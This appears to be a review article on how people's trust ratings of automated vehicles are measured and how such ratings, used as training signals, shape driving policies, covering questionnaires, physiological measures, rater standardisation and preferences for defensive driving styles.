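# Trust ratings of automated driving: how people judge a vehicle's actions, how it explains them, and how the ratings shape its driving policy

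## Driving policies, trust and legibility

In an automated vehicle, software does all the driving for at least part of a journey. The software brakes, yields, overtakes and waits among people who mostly cannot inspect it but form opinions of how it drives. A trust rating records how willing a person says they are to rely on the vehicle, for a single manoeuvre or a whole ride. Researchers collect these ratings to learn whether people will use automated cars. Developers have also begun to use human scores of driving to test and train the software.

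In *Trust in what?*, Ekman, Johansson and colleagues (2021) had eighteen people ride in what they took to be a self-driving Volvo on a closed test course in Sweden. A test driver in the back seat, whom the researchers introduced as a technician, was driving the car. In one scene, the car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h while someone waited at the kerb. In one driving style it slowed gently and tried to keep rolling; in the other it braked harder and came to a full stop. The pedestrian could cross either way. The scene raises three separate questions: whether the passenger trusted the car, whether the pedestrian understood in time that it would give way, and whether either judgement is evidence of safe driving.

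### What a driving policy takes in and puts out

The driving policy is the part of the software that maps what the vehicle senses to what it does next. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo that specifies a policy's inputs and output. The inputs are images from eight cameras around the car, the car's path over the past four seconds with its speed and acceleration, and a route command (straight, left or right). The command does not cover lane changes, swerves around an obstacle or speed. The output is a trajectory, meaning a path with its timing, for the next five seconds. It has no "yield" label, so yielding at a crossing appears only as a row of future positions that bunch together short of the white stripes.

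A controller turns the trajectory into steering and braking. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes a setup in which the controller applies only the first action of the planned sequence, the car reaches a new position, and the policy runs again on fresh images. The car therefore does not have to complete any plan, and the next plan can change if a pedestrian starts to step off the kerb.

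Older systems divide this work among separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. An engineer can check whether such a system detected the pedestrian, and then whether it predicted that she would step out. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this makes failures relatively easy to interpret, but note that information is lost between modules. End-to-end policies learn the mapping as a whole. Many of them still contain internal maps or lists of objects, but on this account they are end-to-end because training adjusts those parts to improve the final driving behaviour.

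A learned policy gives its users no readable reason for its actions. Training adjusts the network's weights until it produces good trajectories, and doesn't require any one number in the network to stand for "pedestrian" or "right of way". Individual units often respond to several unrelated things. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a small one-camera policy to study how it works internally. The policy condenses the scene into a list of 384 unlabelled numbers, and any reason for slowing at a crossing is somewhere in that list. It then generates candidate trajectories from the list, scores each one and picks the one with the best score.

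The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to read them. It re-expresses the list as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The features fell into four clusters: slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route command in 98.3% of cases, which is partly expected because the route command is one of the policy's inputs. The camera image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features directly and for another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs, which leaves about two thirds to the command and the car's own recent motion. Tests with edited images were more informative. Particular features responded when the researchers changed a traffic light or a stop sign, and turning single features up or down altered the braking in a regular way.

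Engineers with access to the network can use these methods, but passengers cannot. The methods are also new, and *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) finds that the field still lacks general ways of describing what such models do and why they fail. Some policies also produce a sentence explaining their actions, but that sentence is another output of the model and may not name what caused the car to brake.

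### Legibility and predictability

When people have no understandable reason for a vehicle's action, they judge it by its motion. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties of motion that roboticists had tended to treat as one, and Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, developed the distinction at length. Motion is legible when an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the early part of the movement. Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

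Their standard example is a robot hand that reaches for one of two objects standing close together. People expect efficient movement, so the direct reach is the predictable one, but at first it looks much the same whichever object the hand is reaching for. Swinging wide, away from the wrong object, is more legible because it reveals the target sooner, though it looks odd to anyone who already knew the target. Similarly, a friend who opened someone's diary would expect a scrawl, even though it is less legible than the careful handwriting people use for strangers. When only one goal is plausible, the same motion is both predictable and legible, which is probably why people so easily confuse the two properties. The experiments confirmed that the properties can conflict. They also showed that exaggerating the motion beyond a certain point confused observers and lowered their confidence in what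 the robot was doing.

At the crossing, the car's two possible goals are to give way and to drive on. A passenger who knows the car is going to stop expects it to brake late and smoothly, but from the kerb, the start of that approach may look the same as that of a car that isn't stopping. Slowing earlier and harder shows the pedestrian sooner that the car will stop, but is somewhat worse for the people inside; one of Ekman and colleagues' passengers said the gentler style felt "a bit sluggish and a bit stupid". Applying legibility to cars as well as robot arms is an analogy, but the definition allows it, since Dragan and Srinivasa, who also give a formula for legibility, note that the goal can be an outcome instead of an object.

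### Trust, and what studies mix with it

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They distinguish this attitude from behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, which influences the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances permit. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on.

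On this view, a trust rating is closer to intention than trust itself is, because it reports willingness. The difference matters little for a driver, whose use of the controls shows whether she relies on the system, but it matters more for a passenger in a driverless car. Once seated, the passenger relies on the car completely, whatever she thinks of it, so her attitude shows only in what she reports or whether she rides again.

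Trust in automation can be too high as well as too low. It is calibrated when it matches what the system can do; Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They illustrate distrust with paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. A pedestrian overtrusts an automated car if she steps out in front of one that has not detected her, and distrusts it if she stays on the kerb when it has already stopped. *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) reviews research which found that people who drive with automation without encountering its limits soon overestimate it.

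Lee and See add the idea of resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. In a 2018 simulator study by Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, 56 participants drove with automated systems of low and high capability. Trust rose after the researchers told drivers what the system could and could not do, and average trust in the two systems was then similar. Khastgir and colleagues take the result as support for informing drivers about safety limits. Similar trust in unequal systems could also be a sign of poor resolution, although a driver who knows a weak system's limits may reasonably trust it to work within them.

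Questionnaires often ask about comfort, perceived safety and acceptance alongside trust. Comfort has no agreed definition in driving; Beggiato and colleagues describe it as a feeling of well-being that goes with positive experiences. For *Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving*, Peng, Horn, Madigan and colleagues (2024) convened nine experts because little research existed on what influences comfort or how to measure it. Perceived safety is how safe a person feels. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) distinguishes it from physical safety, which simulator studies usually measure by counting collisions. Acceptance is the willingness to use such vehicles or, for people outside them, to share the road with them.

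Comfort, trust, perceived safety and actual safety don't always go together, even in a single stop. A hard brake for a child who runs onto the crossing is uncomfortable but may well raise trust. A passenger can also feel safe in a car that has failed to detect the child.

Studies nonetheless treat perceived safety, comfort and trust as overlapping, and they disagree about how. Beggiato and colleagues count perceived safety as an aspect of comfort. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) uses perceived safety as a synonym for psychological safety, which its authors had earlier defined to include both comfort and trust. *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles* (2023) combines safety and trust into one factor, keeps comfort separate, and treats both factors as influences on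 acceptance. Two studies that report a rise in "perceived safety" may therefore have measured different things. If developers tuned a driving policy to raise one of these merged scores, smoother braking alone might raise it, and the score would not show whether trust had changed.

### Who judges the car

The passenger at the crossing sees the road ahead and feels the braking, but she can't see what the software has detected unless a display shows it. *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles* suggests that passengers may perceive more risk than drivers do, because they may not understand what the car is about to do and cannot intervene. She has her own safety, travel time and motion sickness to consider, but she also judges the driving partly on behalf of others. When Ekman and colleagues asked their passengers about low points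 in trust at the crossing and when the car passed a cyclist, the passengers mentioned the presence of another person as well as the driving style.

Pedestrians and cyclists can judge an automated car only by its speed, its distance and perhaps its empty driver's seat. They cannot see its route command or tell whether it has detected them, which matters most to them. *Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance* (2023) lists "being detected" among its indicators of trust. People on foot or on a bicycle have the most to lose in a collision, and they did not choose to ride in the car. Even so, in one survey cited in the same paper, cyclists and motorcyclists generally trusted human drivers more, but trusted automated vehicles more to make their own safety a priority.

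Drivers behind an automated car can see it brake, but the car may well block their view of the pedestrian it is braking for. They risk a rear-end collision, or at least a delay, yet developers have seldom asked these drivers for their views. Scarì and colleagues found that researchers mostly use simulations with no human drivers to test controllers meant to interact with human drivers, and that the study behind one of the most influential of these controllers had eight participants.

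Paid raters judge afterwards from recordings, and in some respects they see more than anyone at the scene. Xu and colleagues gave theirs a 20-second replay with camera images, a map, annotations on every road user and several candidate trajectories. The raters scored three of these trajectories for safety, legality, reaction time, needless braking and efficiency. They could move back and forth in time, so they could see what the pedestrian did next, which was information the car did not have. They felt no braking, faced no risk on the road, and were not asked whether they would trust the car. Another weakness of the replay is that road users move as they did on the day, whichever trajectory is being rated, so a pedestrian who set off because the real car slowed will also set off in front of a candidate that does not slow.

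Judgements from any of these people influence the policy in roughly the same way. The car slows for the crossing, and someone interprets the slowing and gives it a number or prefers it to an alternative. Developers collect many such judgements and may use them to fit a reward model, a function that predicts how those people would score new behaviour. Training then shifts the policy towards trajectories with high scores, so the car brakes a little earlier or later at the next crossing. Guan and colleagues list rater preference among the signals that developers use to train driving policies. Unless someone records the reason along with the number, a 3 from a passenger who disliked the jolt has the same effect on the policy as a 3 from a passenger who feared for the pedestrian.

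## How trust in a manoeuvre is measured

Researchers can measure a passenger's trust in a manoeuvre, such as a stop at a crossing, in several ways. They can question her after the ride or just after the stop, give her a button to hold while she feels uneasy, observe whether she takes the wheel, or record signals from her eyes, skin or brain. The methods differ in how precisely they link the measurement to the manoeuvre, and in how sure researchers can be that they are measuring trust.

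### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is Jian, Bisantz and Drury's scale, published in 2000. It has twelve statements about an automated system, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", and the passenger rates each from 1 to 7. Researchers usually reverse the scores on the negative statements and then average all twelve. *Acceptance and Trust* describes the scale as the current standard for automated vehicles.

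The scale responds to how well a system performs. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), 270 people each read a description of one of three AI systems. Those who read about a self-driving car that performed well trusted it far more (by 1.6 standard deviations) than those who read about one that performed badly. Their trust scores also predicted whether they would want to use the car, even after accounting for age, gender and a general tendency to trust machines.

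Averaging the items assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust, as Jian and colleagues proposed. In a preregistered online experiment with 1,485 people, Scharowski and Perrig found that the answers formed two factors, one for trust and one for distrust. A passenger who feels little of either, perhaps because she knows nothing about such cars, scores near the middle of the averaged scale, as does one who feels a lot of both.

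Answering twelve questions also interrupts a drive, so researchers tend to ask them at the end. By then trust may have fallen and recovered. *The More You Know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019) found such dips after take-overs and malfunctions. In one study described in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2026), 36 people rode an automated shuttle for about eight minutes. A questionnaire afterwards showed that a display of the shuttle's driving data improved the ride, but it could not assess individual situations. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a three-item version of Jian's scale for more frequent use.

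The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving is closer to the manoeuvre. It builds on a distinction by Hoff and Bashir between a person's general tendency to trust, the trust she has learned from experience, and her trust in a particular situation. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) gives its six statements, which viewers rated from 1 to 7 after each video:

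- I trusted the automation in this situation.
- I would have performed better than the automated vehicle.
- The vehicle performed well enough for me to engage in other activities.
- The situation was risky.
- The vehicle made a safe judgement.
- The vehicle reacted appropriately to the environment.

In *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, Holthausen (2020) tested the scale with videos and then in a driving simulator. Scores after a near-failure differed from scores after uneventful drives, and situational trust was separable from general trust. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) also treats situational trust as related to, but distinct from, what Jian's scale measures.

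The six items don't all concern trust, however. If the car stops well for a child who runs into the road, a passenger can agree strongly both that the situation was risky and that the car reacted appropriately. The wording also varies between studies. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) used "unsafe judgment" in place of "safe judgment", so anyone who pools the data has to reverse that item first. Six items are also harder to answer in traffic than during a video, which can be paused, because the car may reach the next junction before the passenger has finished.

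### Votes, levers and buttons

A single question is quicker. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) adapted one from the situational scale, asking viewers how comfortable they would feel relying on the vehicle "in this specific situation". Many researchers write their own question, which makes results hard to compare between studies.

*TRUCE-AV* (Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues, 2025) collected both single trust votes and a continuous discomfort signal. Its 31 participants sat through two automated drives of 11 to 12 minutes in a fixed simulator. After each event, such as a pedestrian crossing or an ambulance overtaking, a console prompted them for a trust vote from 1 to 10 while the car drove on. Each person gave ten votes in the first drive and seven in the second. Throughout both drives, they also held a lever and pressed it harder the less comfortable they felt. The simulator recorded this as a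 discomfort value from 0 to 100, sampled 300 times a second.

A vote covers the whole event, so it can't distinguish late braking from a rough stop, and the passenger gives it when she already knows that nothing went wrong. The lever records feelings as they occur, but it measures discomfort rather than trust. Trust and discomfort were strongly negatively correlated, at −0.73 in the first drive and −0.97 in the second. Either the drives contained little that was uncomfortable but trustworthy, or participants didn't separate the two feelings. Most trust votes were also high, which leaves few examples of the low trust that a developer would most want to study.

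A button records trust only as present or absent. In *When Three Share the Ride*, a 2026 virtual-reality study, 36 people rode in groups of three through four ten-minute trials. Software drove in two trials, and a member of the group drove in the other two. Riders held a trigger whenever they lost trust and released it when trust returned, and the researchers calculated the share of the trial that each rider spent holding it.

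The average was 2.7%, or about 16 seconds. It was highest, at 5.6%, in the automated ride whose only planned event was a motorway exit, and was 2.5% in the automated ride with a roadblock and an overturned car. The conversations after the trials suggest why a press is hard to interpret. Eight of the twelve groups talked about uncertainty over the route, and eight talked about missing or unclear signals, such as indicators. A rider who thinks the car has taken the wrong exit holds the same trigger as one who fears a crash. Riders also talked during the trials, so one person's alarm could lead another to press, and the three triggers in a car don't give independent measurements.

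Riders who held the trigger longer reported less trust on a seven-item questionnaire (r = −0.41), but each measure accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the other. The study presents the correlation as covering automated rides alone, but its statistics imply 120 pairs of scores, and 36 people in two automated rides could supply only 72. The passengers in the human-driven rides would supply the other 48, so the correlation probably mixes trust in software with trust in a friend who is driving.

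Schneider and colleagues gave passengers on real roads an app with three emojis each for rating how pleasant the moment was, how excited they felt and how much in control they felt. These are emotions, from which trust can only be inferred. Passengers gave almost no positive ratings, which suggests that they used the app when something bothered them. In the final study, with 32 people in an automated car, the ratings clustered at roughly the same places on the route as peaks in breathing rate, but shortly after them. A developer who matched each rating to the trajectory at the moment of the tap could therefore attribute it to the wrong part of the drive.

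### Taking over control

A driver's decision to take the wheel seems like better evidence of her trust than a questionnaire answer, because she is acting on her judgement. Ayoub and colleagues compared the two measures. They showed 42 students videos of an automated car approaching hazards, paused each video for nine seconds before the car acted, and asked, "Would you like to take over control?" After the car acted, the students could change their answer, and then they filled in the situational scale.

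One group saw only successes in the first ten videos, and the other saw only failures. In the next twenty, the car succeeded 95%, 80% or 70% of the time, depending on the session. Reported trust soon followed the car's actual performance in both groups. Answers about taking over still depended on the first ten videos, so reported trust can evidently change sooner than people's intentions to take over.

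The researchers summarised the take-over answers with an "agreement fraction", the share of scenes in which the student's first answer matched the outcome, meaning no take-over when the car coped or a take-over when it failed. A student who never wanted to take over would score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70 in the three sessions, although her willingness to rely on the car had not changed. The fraction therefore depends on both the student's trust and the car's accuracy. The students also only said whether they would take over, since they could not take the wheel.

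Real take-overs are also an ambiguous measure of trust. A driver who trusts the car may still take over because she enjoys driving or wants a different lane, and one who distrusts it may fail to take over because she is overloaded. The measure can't be used in a car without controls, since the passenger has no way to take over.

### Eyes, skin and brain

Bodily measurements, such as gaze, can be taken throughout the ride without questioning the passenger. The usual argument for measuring gaze is that people who trust a car watch the road less. In *Real autonomous driving from a passenger's perspective*, Strauch, Mühl and colleagues sorted passengers' eye movements into safety-relevant and other glances and collected trust ratings, both on the road and in a simulator. *When Three Share the Ride* notes that the correlation between gaze and trust is inconsistent across the wider literature.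 A passenger may watch the road closely because she is worried or because she has never been in such a car before.

The same group at Ulm University compared trust ratings with skin conductance, which rises as the sweat glands become more active. Eleven students sat in the back of a research car on public roads and rode the same route twice, once with a human driving and once with the software. They trusted the human somewhat more (4.61 against 4.30), and their skin conductance was lower with the human driving as the car joined an express road. Students with higher trust tended to have lower conductance, but the correlations (−0.59 for the human's drive and −0.44 for the software's) were not statistically significant in so small a group. The researchers also noted that the students wore warm clothing because the day was cold, and that the car heated up as its computers ran, which could have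 made them sweat for reasons unrelated to trust.

Researchers put 24 students in the passenger seat of a fixed simulator and held the room temperature constant. Software controlled every drive, but in half of them an experimenter pretended to steer. The car began to overtake either 150 m behind the vehicle in front (defensive) or 80 m behind it (sporty).

Trust was highest for the defensive "human" at 5.69, followed by the defensive software at 4.75, the sporty "human" at 4.18 and the sporty software at 4.05. Skin conductance also distinguished the defensive "human" from the other drives, but unlike the ratings, it did not distinguish the defensive software from the two sporty drives. Across individuals, the two measures correlated significantly in only one of the four conditions. These results support the claim that skin conductance registers arousal and that some causes of arousal also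 lower trust. This is a weaker claim than the close relation between trust and skin conductance that the researchers describe.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined EEG with eye tracking, Jian's scale and a distrust button to assess trust in 13 people in a simulator. Everyone saw a smooth drive first, then an aggressive and a hesitant one in random order. The aggressive car clipped kerbs and overshot corners, while the hesitant one crept, braked early and stopped for too long.

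Aggressive driving lowered trust scores. Hesitant driving did not lower them significantly (p = 0.77), though thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest fall. EEG power over the front of the brain fell in both drives, and long fixations rose from about 115 in the smooth drive to 201 in the hesitant one. Li and colleagues suggest that this may reflect reduced trust in the hesitant car's decisions, but the participants' own ratings do little to support that interpretation. Frontal activity also changes with mental workload, and hesitant driving probably takes longer over the same route, which leaves more time for fixations. Because the smooth drive always came first, fatigue or familiarity could also account for some of the differences. Developers who want to use brain signals as a training reward would face the same ambiguities.

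There are also practical problems on the road. Schneider and colleagues dropped EEG because their four-channel headband gave inconsistent data. Better results needed at least twelve electrodes, which are awkward to wear and protrude from the head during hard braking. They also dropped heart rate, which showed no significant relation to the driving or to passengers' feelings, but kept the breathing measurements. One cluster of breathing peaks coincided with a lane change in which the car came unusually close to the kerb. In an earlier study, however, some peaks had no visible cause and may have come from passengers talking to the safety operator.

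Bhalla and colleagues report a much stronger result. Their best model used gaze, heart rate and facial expression to predict the trust vote correctly 94% of the time, but the test was probably too easy. They filled the gaps between votes with straight lines, then cut the recordings into ten-second windows that started a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring windows overlapped by 99% and had almost the same label. They don't describe keeping each person's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. Without that separation, a model can score well by recognising faces and moments from its training data.

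The same signals explained at most 17% of the variation in discomfort. The discomfort data needed no interpolation, and in the second drive they had an almost perfect negative correlation with trust. Facial expression contributed most to the trust prediction, in contrast to the finding of *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025). A convincing test would check the model's trust predictions for people whose data were not used to train it.

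### When raters use a scale differently

Bhalla and colleagues adjusted heart rate and facial expression for differences between people but did not adjust the trust votes. A 7 from someone who rarely votes lower therefore counts the same as a 7 from someone who rarely votes higher. This can reverse the ranking of two manoeuvres. In an example with invented numbers, Anna and Ben each take four rides and rate early and late braking on a seven-point scale. By chance, Anna gets mostly late braking and Ben mostly early braking.

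| | Early braking | Late braking |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's ratings | 7 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Ben's ratings | 3, 3, 3 | 2 |
| Raw average | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Average after standardising | +0.87 | −0.87 |

Anna and Ben both prefer early braking, yet late braking has the higher raw average because most of its ratings came from Anna, who rates generously. To standardise the ratings, a researcher subtracts each person's mean from each of their ratings and divides the result by that person's standard deviation. Anna's mean is 6.25 and her standard deviation is 0.43, so her 7 becomes +1.73 and each 6 becomes −0.58. Ben's mean is 2.75 with the same standard deviation, so each 3 becomes +0.58 and his 2 becomes −1.73. Early braking now has the higher average, which matches both people's preference.

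Standardising removes each person's general level of trust. Ben's 3 for early braking may mean that he would never ride in the car again, but it becomes a positive score. Standardising can also exaggerate small differences, so a one-point gap that Anna might call trivial becomes more than two standard deviations. The results depend on which rides each person had. If Ben's car had driven worse all day, standardising would remove that difference as though it came from his temperament. The calculation fails for a rater who gives every ride the same score, because the standard deviation is zero.

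The alternative is to show Anna and Ben both manoeuvres in the same scene and ask which they prefer. Both choose early braking, without having to use a rating scale. Researchers can turn many such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. However, a choice doesn't show how strong the preference is or how much the person trusts either manoeuvre. Early braking would also win if both people found it frightening and late braking slightly more so. Also asking one absolute question, such as whether the person would ride again, would recover some of this missing information.

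### Video, simulator, headset and road

People who rate a car from an online video see a fixed view and cannot feel the car brake. But every viewer sees the same scene, and researchers can stage events that would be unacceptable on a road. Ayoub and colleagues, for example, showed the car hitting a broken-down truck in fog. They added bad weather to the failures but to only three of the successes, so viewers may have learned to base their distrust on the weather as much as on the car's driving.

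A fixed simulator adds a seat, controls, wide screens and sound. Bhalla and colleagues' participants rated their simulator's realism at 3.8 out of 5. The seat stays still, though, so raters see and hear a hard stop but don't feel it. A virtual-reality headset surrounds the rater with the scene and lets her turn to look at a hazard or at the person beside her. It usually doesn't reproduce braking forces either, and the scene may be too empty. Half the groups in *When Three Share the Ride* remarked on missing traffic, missing pedestrians or a lack of realism.

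Motion itself can lower ratings. *Bumpy Ride?* (2025) compared touch, hand and gaze control of an in-car interface in a moving vehicle and at a standstill. Average trust was 3.98 with movement and 4.35 without, and perceived safety was also lower with movement. Participants were using an interface, not judging a manoeuvre, so the size of the effect may not carry over to driving. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that ratings given in a stationary seat predict ratings on the road.

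On a real road, the passenger feels the braking and could be hurt, so her trust involves a real risk. She also sees the safety operator, whom German law required in Schneider and colleagues' vehicles, and may be trusting him to step in. Other traffic changes from ride to ride, so two passengers rarely judge the same manoeuvre. In the Ulm road study, the software took 36 seconds longer than the human driver to complete the route, and the researchers could not tell how much of the difference in trust came from the slower driving. A closed course with a staged pedestrian, like the one Ekman and colleagues used, lets passengers feel the vehicle's motion and lets researchers repeat the same scene, but passengers may suspect that nothing can really go wrong.

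## How passengers rate driving styles and manoeuvres

Most experiments suggest that people tend to prefer a car that drives more calmly than they do, although how much more calmly varies with the manoeuvre and the traffic. Researchers who teach cars from human demonstrations have often assumed instead that passengers want the car to copy their own driving style.

### The passenger's own style

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people prefer a car that drives as they do. Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile route in a basic simulator with a steering wheel and a projection screen. The route had fourteen tasks, such as changing lane behind a slowing car or turning left at traffic lights. The students later returned as passengers and rode through some of the same tasks in four styles: their own from the first session,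 another student's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded for comparison. They rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving, without knowing that one of the four was theirs.

The design works only if people don't recognise their own driving. In pilot runs some of them did, because they remembered struggling with the simulator's stiff brake and twitchy steering. Basu and colleagues adjusted the controls and smoothed the sideways wobble on the expressway without changing the gaps between cars. They also changed the scenery, the other cars and the order of the tasks.

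The researchers scored each drive for defensiveness by averaging standardised measures such as the distance to the car in front, the braking distance and the speed in turns. The styles that students rated highest were significantly more defensive than their own (t = −2.58, p = 0.012). Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their own style. Defensiveness scores for the style they thought was their own had a correlation of 0.86 with scores for the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with scores for their actual style.

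Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. Students' preference for a ride correlated with how similar they thought it was to their own driving, but they gave both ratings in the same interview, so a student who enjoyed a ride may have decided afterwards that it resembled her own driving. Under either explanation, a recording of how a person drives is a poor guide to how she wants to be driven.

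The evidence is weak, though. Only nine of the fifteen students preferred another style on any task, which implies that the other six always rated their own highest or tied for highest. The analysis also seems to treat several ratings from one student as independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, started from the opposite hypothesis, that people would like their own driving best. They used a much better simulator, with a complete car cabin on a moving platform and a digital copy of a German country road with more than thirty bends and four oncoming trucks. Participants first steered along the road themselves, supposedly to get to know it, while the software controlled the speed and secretly recorded their steering. They were then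 driven along it in four styles, in dry weather and in rain.

The researchers based three of the four styles on measurements of real drivers. The passive style used the 15th percentile of those measurements and moved over by about 20 cm to give oncoming trucks more room. The lane-centred style kept to the middle of the lane. The sporty style used the 85th percentile and cut corners. The fourth style replayed the participant's own steering.

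| Style | Cap on sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Trust (out of 5) | Ride comfort (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 3.90 | 3.95 | 8.40 |
| Lane-centred | 4.73 | 3.89 | 7.92 |
| Own replay | none set | 3.55 | 7.06 |
| Sporty | 5.65 | 3.04 | 5.80 |

Participants rated the passive style about one standard deviation higher than the sporty one on trust and 1.3 higher on comfort. They also rated it above a replay of their own steering, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations on trust and 0.7 on comfort, and both differences were statistically significant. The passive and lane-centred styles differed significantly only on comfort. Participants may have marked the replay down for clumsiness as well as style, since people steer less steadily in a simulator than on a road. The averages exclude ten of the 42 recruits, who dropped out with motion sickness and may well have been the people who would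 have minded sharp cornering most.

Ekman and colleagues found a similar result in a real car on the Swedish test course, where the median trust score was 6 out of 7 for their defensive style and 5 for their aggressive one. The Ulm simulator study also found higher trust in defensive software than in sporty software. However, *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour* (Manchon, Bueno and Navarro, 2022) lists several studies with results favouring defensive or lawful driving, but also two that found no overall effect of style. One compared familiar with unfamiliar driving, and the other compared familiar, defensive and dynamic driving.

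Studies using different methods, including research in a moving vehicle, have found that aggressive driving lowers trust. The evidence that people prefer a calmer style than their own is weaker, because both experiments that replayed people's driving to them took place in simulators.

### When the scene changes the rating

In Basu and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the driving style students preferred and their own style differed significantly between tasks. Students wanted a car that drove more defensively than they did when a slow vehicle forced a lane change as another came up fast, and when the car stopped at traffic lights and then turned left. In an easier lane change, they wanted a car that drove less defensively than they did. Several students had driven more cautiously than the defensive car and disliked their own style when they saw it as passengers. One said of their own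 driving, "I felt like we gave a lot of room".

Ekman and colleagues compared a defensive and an aggressive driving style in seven situations. Trust differed significantly in three: stopping at a red light, stopping at an automatic barrier and passing a cyclist. It did not differ significantly at the zebra crossing. After each run, passengers drew a curve of how their trust had changed. At the overtaking manoeuvre, they marked six low points in the defensive style and seven in the aggressive one. One passenger said "it is the situation that has an effect." With only eighteen people, the study could easily have missed moderate differences. The order in which people experienced the styles also affected the scores in three situations, so some passengers were probably rating the second style by comparison with the first.

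Passengers also seem to judge whether an action has a visible reason. *How should autonomous vehicles overtake other drivers?* (Ritchie, Watson and colleagues, 2019) describes a road trial by the British Venturer project in which an automated car passed a parked vehicle. The automated car's occupants trusted it more when there was oncoming traffic than when the road was clear, although passing with oncoming traffic looks riskier. This may be because the car slowed down both times, and only the oncoming traffic gave people a reason for it.

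Weather had a more selective effect in the German simulator, where rain made the sporty style more stressful. Relaxation ratings for that style fell from 6.11 to 5.09 out of 10, and participants thought the sporty car assessed the situation less well. These results suggest that a policy that always drives passively needs little adjustment for rain, but they are a reason to make a sporty mode gentler when it rains.

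### How much room to leave after overtaking

Ritchie and colleagues varied only the distance between the two cars when an overtaking car starts to pull back in, rather than comparing whole driving styles. They tested nine distances, from 1 to 88 metres, on a British motorway. Sixty people took part in three simulator experiments, and ninety watched videos of the same scenes. After each manoeuvre, people answered fifteen questions about the vehicle's character, and the researchers averaged the answers into a rating from 1 to 7.

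Ratings rose steeply with distance, almost in a straight line, up to about 28 metres, then levelled off. Beyond 48 metres they fell slightly, perhaps because a car that stays out too long seems to be hogging the lane. In the first experiment, distance explained about 84% of the variation in ratings that remained after accounting for differences between people and the effect of their viewpoint. Ratings did not differ significantly according to whether people sat in the overtaking car or drove the car it overtook.

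At 60 mph, 28 metres is a gap of about one second, half of what British guidance recommends for following another car. People were content with this gap, so a policy tuned until ratings stopped improving would follow too closely by that guidance.

Sweat-gland responses only partly matched the ratings. Drivers were more likely to show one when a car cut in very close, at 1 or 3 metres, but even then at most 55% of cases produced a response. Distance had no reliable effect on the responses of passengers in the overtaking car, though they rated the close manoeuvres just as badly. They probably had a poorer view of the gap behind them and felt less threatened by it. A developer who relied on passengers' sweat-gland responses would have missed a manoeuvre that both drivers and passengers disliked.

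Drivers in the simulator were more forgiving of a sharp pull-in when a third vehicle followed the overtaking car by only half a second, especially at 8 metres. They may have thought the car was getting out of the way. At 1 and 3 metres they were no more forgiving. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation, and did not appear in the video experiments.

The videos also changed the ratings. In two of the three comparisons, people who watched a screen rated short gaps less harshly and long gaps less generously than people in the simulator did. This flattened the curve, so subtracting a constant from online ratings wouldn't correct them. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that a video conveys less threat, and they caution that a road may differ from their simulator in the same way. The 28-metre figure comes only from simulators and videos, so it needs to be checked on a road before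 it is used in a vehicle.

### Junctions and familiarity

An automated vehicle can be cautious without driving like a human, because its sensors and radio links to other vehicles may detect that a junction is clear before a person could see round the corner. Oliveira, Proctor and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Style*, asked whether passengers would trust a vehicle that drove as if it had this information. They put 43 employees of a large car manufacturer into small driverless pods without steering wheels or pedals, in a warehouse partitioned into streets. Each person rode alone four times, for about four minutes.

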